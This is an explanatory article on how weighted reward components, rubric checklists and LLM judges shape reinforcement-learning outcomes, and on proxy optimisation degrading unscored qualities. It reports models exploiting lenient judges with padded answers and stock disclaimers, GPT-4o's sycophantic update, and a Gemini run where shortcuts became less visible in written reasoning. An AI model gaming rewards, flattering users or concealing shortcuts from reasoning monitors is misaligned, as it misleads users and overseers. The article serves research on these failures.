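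### Turning down the length weight

If stated weights worked as intended, lowering the weight on brevity should make a model's answers longer. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with their 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on the 4,000-token limit from 1 to 0.25. These are the results on AIME, where the untrained model exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

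| Length weight | GRPO: over the limit | GRPO: correct | GDPO: over the limit | GDPO: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 0.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 3.9% | 54.7% |

Halving the weight hardly changed how often the model broke the limit. Violations clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25, and the model still kept more than 95% of its responses within the limit. Accuracy under GRPO rose as the weight fell, but only by about 3 points over the whole range.

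Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rewards' unequal difficulty, since a model maximises a much easier reward almost regardless of its weight. The vanishing weight may also contribute under GRPO, because AIME-level problems produce many groups with no correct answer. It can't be the whole explanation, because changing the weight had little effect under GDPO either. The weight became a more reliable control when the model earned length credit only for correct answers.

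Weights can work much as intended when no component is especially easy to satisfy. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a voice-cloning model with rewards for speaker similarity, intelligibility and sound quality, dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the batch. With this normalisation, raising the weight on sound quality from 0.2 to 1.0 made quality improve faster and similarity more slowly. At 0.2, quality hovered around its starting value, and they settled on 0.4. Without the normalisation, quality rose quickly and similarity lagged, as one would expect from the larger spread of the quality scores.

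### What separate normalisation leaves unsolved

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation has the same effect as dividing its weight by that standard deviation. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that because GDPO does this for each prompt, its weights on the raw scores differ between prompts, and a reward that varies little on a prompt gets a larger weight there. A reward can therefore end up with more weight than one the designer considered more important.

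For example, a group of eight responses might contain six that are correct but long, one that is wrong and long, and one that is wrong and short. Correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity has a weight of 0.9.

| Response | Weighted total | GRPO advantage | Sum of separately normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1.0 | +0.42 | +0.24 |
| Wrong but short | 0.9 | +0.11 | +0.65 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −2.63 | −2.07 |

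Under the stated weights, a correct answer scores higher than a short guess. Normalising each score separately ranks the guess first. Only one response is short, so brevity has a lower standard deviation than correctness (0.33 compared with 0.43), and dividing by the standard deviation increases its weight more. The weights on the raw scores become 2.7 for brevity and 2.3 for correctness.

Equal influence is also the wrong target when one component is much easier than the other. Li and colleagues' models collapsed under MO-GRPO as badly as under the plain sum, with a pass@4 of 0.217 in the larger model's brevity run. Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO, which largely avoided the collapse in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs.

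Even after normalisation, correlation between the rewards affects each reward's covariance with the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1, weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, their covariances with the total are 1.3 and 1.1, so they have nearly equal influence despite the stated ratio of 2 to 1. With a correlation of −0.6, the covariances are 0.7 and −0.1, and selection pushes the second reward down despite its positive weight.

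Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the overlap between the rewards before adding them, a step called whitening. They also normalised over the batch instead of each prompt's group. In tool calling with three rewards, their method reached a training reward 3.8% higher than GDPO's, and its reward was higher in all seven pairs of runs. But its accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower.

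Whitening can also turn a positive weight into a negative one. In a mathematics run, the rewards for accuracy and format had a correlation of about 0.98, and the stated weights were 1 and 0.3. After whitening, the weights on the normalised rewards were 2.94 and −2.01. The model learned to avoid the required format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

The right correction depends on what the designer meant by the weight. Someone who puts 0.3 in front of a length score may mean that a point of length is worth 0.3 points of accuracy. In that case, the weighted sum of raw scores is already correct and needs no adjustment for correlation. They may instead want length to have a weight of 0.3 apart from whatever it shares with accuracy, which is what whitening aims for. Or they may want the covariance between the length score and the total to be 0.3, which takes another formula. Designers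 rarely say which they intend.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the balance between reward signals.

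The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

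Adding a component can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight doesn't change. A reward used alone has a correlation of 1 with the total. Adding a second, uncorrelated reward with the same effective weight lowers that to 0.71, and if the two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, it drops to 0.5. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI didn't publish the weights from before or after the update. It also didn't say what the primary reward signal measured, how widely each signal varied or how it normalised them. It released no results comparing training with and without the ratings, and called its explanation an early assessment. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the problem came from the new signal's effective weight and how much from the other changes.

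The usual checks before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. A company with access to the training scores could also compare how strongly the primary reward correlates with the total before and after adding a signal. OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a comparison.

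## Checklists with many weighted items

Most of the sums described so far had two or three components. Questions without a single checkable answer, such as requests for medical advice, often need more. Developers write a rubric for each prompt, often with 20 or more weighted criteria, and a judge, usually another language model, marks each one as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

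$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Some rubrics also list faults, and either subtract points for committing them or give credit for avoiding them.

Some judges give graded scores instead of a yes or no. Two criteria with the same stated weight can then have different effective weights, because the gap between the score for meeting a criterion and the score for missing it may be wider for one than for the other. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this can happen even if the judge always scores a met criterion above an unmet one.

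### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

A rubric for a question about a patient's symptoms might give the correct diagnosis a weight of 4, and give suggesting a follow-up visit, listing warning signs and using plain language a weight of 2 each. A response that gets the diagnosis wrong but meets the other three criteria scores 6/10, or 0.6, while one that gets only the diagnosis right scores 0.4.

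The ranking comes from adding the marks, not from a mistake by the judge, and it occurs even though the diagnosis has twice the weight of any other criterion. To reverse it, the designer would have to give the diagnosis a weight above 6, more than all the other criteria combined. This can't work for two essential criteria at once, because they can't both have more than half of the total weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that optimising expected reward will favour the easy criteria. If the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. An extra percentage point on a given criterion therefore adds a fixed amount to the expected reward, however hard it is to achieve. Suppose the same amount of training could either raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 30% to 35% or raise the chance of meeting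 each of the other three criteria from 50% to 90%. The first would add 0.02 to the expected reward, and the second would add 0.24.

This argument is about the objective and doesn't prove that training will behave this way. Before any training, the researchers checked the incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (out of 100) |
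|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the key recommendation changed the reward no more than rewording did. A model could delete it, mention one extra item and end up with a higher reward.

### Credit for content that isn't there

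A response can make up for a missed criterion by meeting easy ones, even when every mark is correct. Real judges also make mistakes, and training can exploit those mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured judge error separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. The weights and the formula were also the same, so any gap between the two scores came from the judging.

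Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had started to receive credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake, at 36% of cases, was giving full credit for a criterion with several parts when the response satisfied only some of them.

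The weaker judge's mistakes also affected results on an outside test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge kept nearly all of its gain.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested judges more directly. They took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%, compared with 93.1% and 95.0% when GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements. The required content therefore had surprisingly little influence on the marks, assuming that GPT-5.5 deleted all of it.

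### Criteria for presence and absence

A more accurate judge didn't solve the whole problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
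|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

To look for an explanation, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what they required. Presence criteria require the response to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Absence criteria require it to be free of something, such as false statements or invented details. Presence criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria had 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

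During training, satisfaction of presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can supply with a standard sentence. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose.

Among the model's answers to a given prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to make more claims, including more incorrect ones. The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met, which suggests that these answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

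Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this part of their evidence is correlational. They didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance of presence and absence criteria, so they can't say that the imbalance caused the decline. The comparison without rubrics also leaned towards short answers, because the judges had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here.

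### Changing how the marks are combined

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to faults that the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes much of it to adding the marks together. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the same criteria but different ways of combining them.

The evaluation used two HealthBench scores. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the responses for both scores, and a different model judged them during training.

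| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

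With the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

Shorter answers barely helped. The training data doesn't seem to be the cause either, because a model trained to imitate sample answers from the same collection scored 66.3 on appropriateness.

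Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group, which changes how much an easy criterion is worth. Suppose that, on the earlier four-criterion rubric, the model gets the diagnosis right 5% of the time and meets each of the other criteria 90% of the time, independently. The table shows how much the expected reward, out of 100, rises when the chance of meeting a criterion increases by one percentage point.

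| Criterion | Weighted sum | All four must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Each other criterion | 0.20 | 0.04 |

ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which specifies an error that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, gave the plain groups 22.4, ProRubric 20.3 and the weighted sum 14.4, so the benefit of the rewriting is less certain than the benefit of grouping.

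Groups of criteria don't have to be scored all-or-nothing. A version of ProRubric that gave each group partial credit scored 36.3, and the single overall score did as well as ProRubric. The researchers conclude that it helps to stop scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results, but they don't claim that all-or-nothing groups are best. Groups can also be too large. With all the criteria in one group, about two thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compared had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

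The failure of reweighting is weaker evidence against weights than it looks. The researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5% of criteria marked as critical and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended with roughly 38% of the positive weight, so the easy criteria could still outweigh them.

These controls changed both how the judge graded and how the scores were combined. The judge read all the criteria in a group together and gave a single verdict, and it read the whole list to give the overall score. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a change in the judge's mistakes. A cleaner test would mark every criterion separately and then combine the same marks in different ways. Grouping could even make judging less reliable, since the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found was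 giving full credit for a partly met criterion.

No way of combining the criteria restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level without largely stopping the model from learning. ProRubric still adds its groups together, so extra material can still raise the score, and the model trained with it wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. The untrained model scored high on appropriateness, but its cautious answers left out most of what the detailed criteria required.

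The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, where many criteria require a derivation and naming a topic earns nothing, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Two judges that compared pairs of science answers without a rubric also disagreed sharply. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum in 1.2% of cases, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90.3%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of cases respectively.

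### Masking the score when an essential criterion fails

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion as essential or additional. It calculates the weighted sum as usual, but sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. This mask is a type of gate. If the diagnosis is essential, the response that misses it drops from 0.6 to 0, while the one that gets only the diagnosis right keeps its 0.4.

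When every response to a prompt fails an essential criterion, the mask also removes the incentive to satisfy easy criteria. Liu and colleagues' rule of giving length credit only to correct answers similarly removed the incentive to be brief when every answer was wrong.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on questions about images and tested it on 15 benchmarks. They compared their method with training that rewarded only correct final answers.

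| Training data | Final answer only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

These gains come from a method that combines the mask with rescaled scores and steps to reduce judge error. For example, a program checks answers where possible, and the judge doesn't see the image, so it can't fill in an answer the response never gave. The comparison doesn't include the same rubric with a plain sum, so it can't show how much the mask contributed.

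*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a more detailed version of the same idea. It links the criteria in a graph and adjusts the credit for each one according to the criteria it depends on. A response would then get little credit for explaining a treatment plan if the diagnosis behind it was wrong.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only on the steps that keep that criterion.

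Dropping criteria at random doesn't stop easy criteria from making up for a missed one. If each criterion in the diagnosis example has a 50% chance of being dropped, the response that misses the diagnosis earns an average of 3 points and the one that gets only the diagnosis right earns 2. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout only rescales the average advantage. Dropout also adds noise, especially for responses whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion.

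Their results are therefore mainly evidence about how models exploit judge errors. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical scores for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training.

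| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores and mostly reduced the later decline. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half of the criteria also cut the share that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the stronger judge rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Dropping 60% in medicine was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

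Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, and chance could explain the smaller gains. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half of the criteria dropped, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than without dropout. The larger model's 7-point gain in science is harder to explain by chance.

A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so that a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain comes from one pair of runs in the setting with repeated runs. In the other pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

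Another variant gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses to each prompt. It scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 when the weights were left unchanged.

### Revising criteria during training

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes the rubric as the model learns. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores for whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. After each stage of training, the method moves weight towards the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often, within limits that keep a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. It also rewrites unclear criteria, and keeps a new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel without changing the requirement.

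Most of this targets judge error. The criteria still enter a weighted sum, so easy ones can still make up for a missed one.

On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than GRPO with a fixed rubric. On the hard part of HealthBench, it gained 2.5 to 3.2 points. The largest gain, from 51.6% to 72.0% on a small Gemma model, is weak evidence for revising rubrics, because Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO with different normalisation, reached 70.8% without revision. Each result comes from one run.

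Fan and Yoon also switched off parts of the method for Qwen3-4B, which scored 13.0 on the hard part of HealthBench with the full method and 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. Keeping both the rubric's wording and its weights fixed lowered the score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. A new model trained with the final version of the rubric from the start reached only 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8, so in that run the final rubric helped little without the process of revising it alongside the model.

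## What happens to the things no component measures

Even a rubric with 20 criteria leaves things out, and Mahmoud and colleagues attributed part of their medical model's decline to such gaps. A weighted sum doesn't penalise the loss of a quality it doesn't score, but that alone doesn't explain why the quality should get worse instead of staying the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) argue in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that unscored qualities get worse because they compete with scored ones for the same limited resources.

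### A model with a fixed budget

Their model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. For a chatbot's answers, the features might be accuracy, clarity and honesty about uncertainty. The designers write a proxy that scores only some of the features, and an optimiser changes the state to raise the proxy. The first theorem needs four assumptions:

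- Every feature has a lowest possible value.
- Resources are limited. Each state has a cost, and only states within the budget are possible. Raising any feature always raises the cost, and a tiny change in a feature changes the cost only slightly.
- The proxy rises whenever a scored feature rises and ignores all the other features.
- The optimiser eventually settles on a state with the highest proxy score that the budget allows.

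Under these assumptions, every unscored feature ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the optimiser has settled on a state with some unscored feature above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, and spending the freed budget on a scored feature would raise the proxy. The state therefore didn't have the highest possible score, which contradicts the fourth assumption.

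The argument holds for any search method and any positive weights on the scored features. It assumes the proxy measures those features perfectly, so the harm doesn't come from measurement error.

The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which means that the optimiser can always gain a little of a scored feature by giving up a little of an unscored one. This is plausible for an answer with a token limit, where caveats take up words that could be used for something else. It's less plausible when one feature supports another. If a model solves more problems when its reasoning is well organised, making the reasoning less organised won't improve accuracy, and training on accuracy alone may keep it organised.

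### An example with three features

Suppose that the true value of a state is $x + y + z$, that no feature can go below zero, and that the budget is

$$2^x + 2^y + 2^z \le 24$$

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The table shows the amount of each feature the optimiser reaches when the proxy is the sum of the scored features.

| Scored features | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | True value |
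|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, $y$ and $z$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9.00 |
| $x$ and $y$ | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 | 7.05 |
| $x$ | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |

Adding $y$ to the proxy recovers more than half of the loss, but $z$ still ends at zero. Changing the weights doesn't raise $z$ either. With weights of 0.9 on $x$ and 0.1 on $y$, the optimiser ends at 4.37 on $x$, 1.20 on $y$ and zero on $z$, for a true value of 5.57.

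An extra component can do harm if its weight is too large. Suppose that $y$ and $z$ matter a tenth as much as $x$, so the true value is $x + 0.1y + 0.1z$. Scoring $x$ alone then gives a true value of 4.46, while scoring $x$ and $y$ equally gives 3.88.

The damage may not appear until late in the optimisation. With the original true value, suppose the proxy scores only $x$ and the optimiser starts with 2 on every feature. It could raise $x$ by first using up the spare budget and then lowering $y$ and $z$ together.

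| Stage | $x$ | $y$ and $z$, each | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.0 | 6.00 |
| No unused budget left | 4.00 | 2.0 | 8.00 |
| | 4.20 | 1.5 | 7.20 |
| | 4.32 | 1.0 | 6.32 |
| End | 4.46 | 0.0 | 4.46 |

While there is unused budget, $x$ can rise without lowering the other two features, and the true value rises with the proxy. After that, each small gain in $x$ requires a loss in the other two features combined that is four times as large at first and 22 times as large by the end. The optimiser keeps raising $x$ because the proxy includes the gain but not the loss.

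If the optimiser had to hold $y$ and $z$ at 2, it would stop at a true value of 8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that when the unscored features stay fixed and the proxy values the scored ones as the true objective does, every increase in the proxy also increases the true objective. But someone would have to identify the unscored features and find a way to keep them fixed, which is hard when the list is long and partly unknown. The KL penalty is a crude substitute because it also discourages changes the designers want.

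Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their proxy scores only the first two, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which has high diversity and well-being. As it optimises the proxy, its true value across all four attributes rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens when the proxy scores any other two of the four.

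### How large the loss can be

In the three-feature example, the floor at zero limits the damage. The next table shows what happens if $z$ can fall below zero and the proxy measures $x$ and $y$.

| Lowest possible $z$ | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.05 | 7.05 |
| −5 | 7.17 | 2.17 |
| −10 | 7.17 | −2.83 |

Lowering $z$ from 0 to −10 raises the proxy by only 0.12, but the optimiser does it anyway.

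Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when losses like this have no limit. If a condition called compactness holds, then for any level of true value, however low, the optimiser ends at or below it whenever some unscored feature can fall far enough. If compactness fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

Compactness requires that the set of states within the resource limit that have at least a given true value, ignoring any floors on the features, includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or has low true value. The condition tends to hold when each feature becomes less valuable or takes more resources to increase as there is more of it, as in the three-feature example.

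Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case where compactness fails and optimising the proxy does no harm. The budget is $x + y \le 5$, the true value is $x + 2y$ and the proxy scores only $y$. A unit of $y$ uses as much of the budget as a unit of $x$ and is always worth twice as much, so putting the whole budget into $y$ maximises both the proxy and the true value. The unscored feature, $x$, still ends at its minimum, as the first theorem requires.

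### Why compactness is the wrong test

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness doesn't identify the cases in which a proxy does harm, because the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

He shows that compactness is too weak a condition with an example that has two features, a true value of $x + y$, a budget of $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and a floor of zero on each feature. The proxy scores only $x$, so the optimiser ends at about 4.25 on $x$ and zero on $y$, wherever it started. That is a small improvement on starting at (2, 2), which is worth 4, but a clear loss from (3, 3), which is worth 6. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The second theorem covers the case where $y$ can fall far enough, which the floor prevents here.

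Compactness is too strong an assumption because it rules out every true objective with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose that no state is worth less than zero. Then every feasible state is worth at least zero, including those with arbitrarily low features, so the set of such states is unbounded and therefore not compact. But a proxy can still do harm when the true objective has a lower limit. Neth's example passes $x + y$ through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The function preserves the ranking of the states, so moving from (3, 3) to the corner is still a loss, although compactness no longer holds.

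### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Low values on the unscored features are harmful only if those features matter enough. Neth proposes two conditions that make this precise. The first, Minimal Balance, supports the following argument:

1. Maximising the proxy drives every unscored feature to its minimum.
2. In every possible state with the highest true value, at least one unscored feature is above its minimum. (This is Minimal Balance.)
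3. Therefore, maximising the proxy doesn't produce the highest true value.

The first premise is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. Neth defends the second by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum, where a good settlement wouldn't leave everyone who missed the negotiations with nothing.

Minimal Balance is easy to accept, but the conclusion is modest. A proxy can fall short of the best possible outcome and still be a large improvement on doing nothing. For that comparison, Neth uses a stronger condition, Actual Balance:

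1. Maximising the proxy drives every unscored feature to its minimum.
2. At the start, some unscored feature is above its minimum, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. (This is Actual Balance.)
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

In the two-feature example, the best state with $y$ at zero is worth 4.25, while the best state overall is worth 6.64. The two starting points compare as follows.

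| Start | Value at the start | Value at the end | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | Holds | Fails |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | Holds | Holds |

Neth's case for Actual Balance resembles Chesterton's fence, the principle that you shouldn't remove a fence before finding out why someone put it up. He argues that the world is already reasonably well rounded, and that there are often reasons for the way things are, even where nobody measures them. His example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for significance falling to its minimum.

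The argument that optimisation makes unmeasured qualities worse is more convincing when the model already has those qualities. A chatbot that gives honest and readable answers could get much worse at both if its next round of training scores neither. A model that can barely write a sentence has much less to lose, and even a crude proxy that leaves out most of what matters may improve it.

Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. Suppose every feature in the three-feature example starts at 2, a state worth 6, and the proxy scores only $x$. Actual Balance fails for $z$ because the state with 3.52 on $x$ and $y$ and zero on $z$ is worth 7.05, and it fails for $y$ in the same way. The optimiser instead drives $y$ and $z$ down together and ends at a state worth 4.46, well below the start. Someone who checks the unscored features one at a time can therefore miss a loss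 that comes from all of them falling at once.

Both conditions avoid the problem with S-shaped functions. Actual Balance depends only on how the true objective ranks the states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Neither requires anyone to say how much better one state is than another, so they suit qualities such as clarity or honesty, which people can often rank but not quantify.

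When such a scale does exist, Neth suggests using it to decide whether better measurement is worth the cost. The designer subtracts the true value that the proxy produces from the highest possible true value, then compares the difference with the cost of finding and maximising the true objective. In the three-feature example, a designer who already scores $x$ and $y$ should measure $z$ if doing so costs less than 1.95. In practice, a designer who can't measure $z$ will usually have to guess this figure too.

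### Long-run results and finite training

All of these arguments concern the state the optimiser finally settles in, not how quickly it gets there. Neth points out that estimating the speed would require further assumptions about the optimiser's route. Under Actual Balance, the true value could fall from the first step or rise for a long time before falling.

On the route in the earlier table, $x$ makes about 96% of its total gain before the true value drops below its starting level. A training run that stopped before that point would have left the true value higher than it started. A run that continued would do most of its damage during the last small improvements in the score, when a chart of the proxy looks almost flat. Other routes could do the damage sooner.

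Real training may never come close to the final state. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the rating for conciseness fell by about half. This fits the direction the theorem predicts, but the rating did not collapse to its minimum, and the result comes from one run of limited length. Stopping early or changing the proxy could avoid the worst of the loss if someone notices when the true value starts to fall.

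The model also leaves out uncertainty and events that the optimiser doesn't control. Such events might keep an unscored feature from reaching its minimum, but Neth thinks it unwise to rely on this, since the same events could just as well move the system to a state where the proxy no longer tracks the true objective.

The first theorem also applies in the common case where designers want $x$ but score $y$ because the two have gone together in the past. Its proof requires only that the proxy rises with the features it scores. If $x$ and $y$ compete for the same budget, $x$ counts as an unscored feature and ends at its minimum, however strong the past correlation was. This is one reason correlations break down under optimisation pressure, as Goodhart observed.

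### A penalty on what a model writes

A penalty can also score a visible sign of a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check how a model reached its result. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

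Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a small training run that wasn't part of any production model to estimate the effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

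Someone who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as their signs did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number with no mention in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Nearly two thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning, so it remained useful to a reader, but it was a much less reliable way to count them.

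In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The ordinary reward for completing tasks could have caused the rise in shortcuts by itself, so this result is not evidence that the penalty caused that rise.

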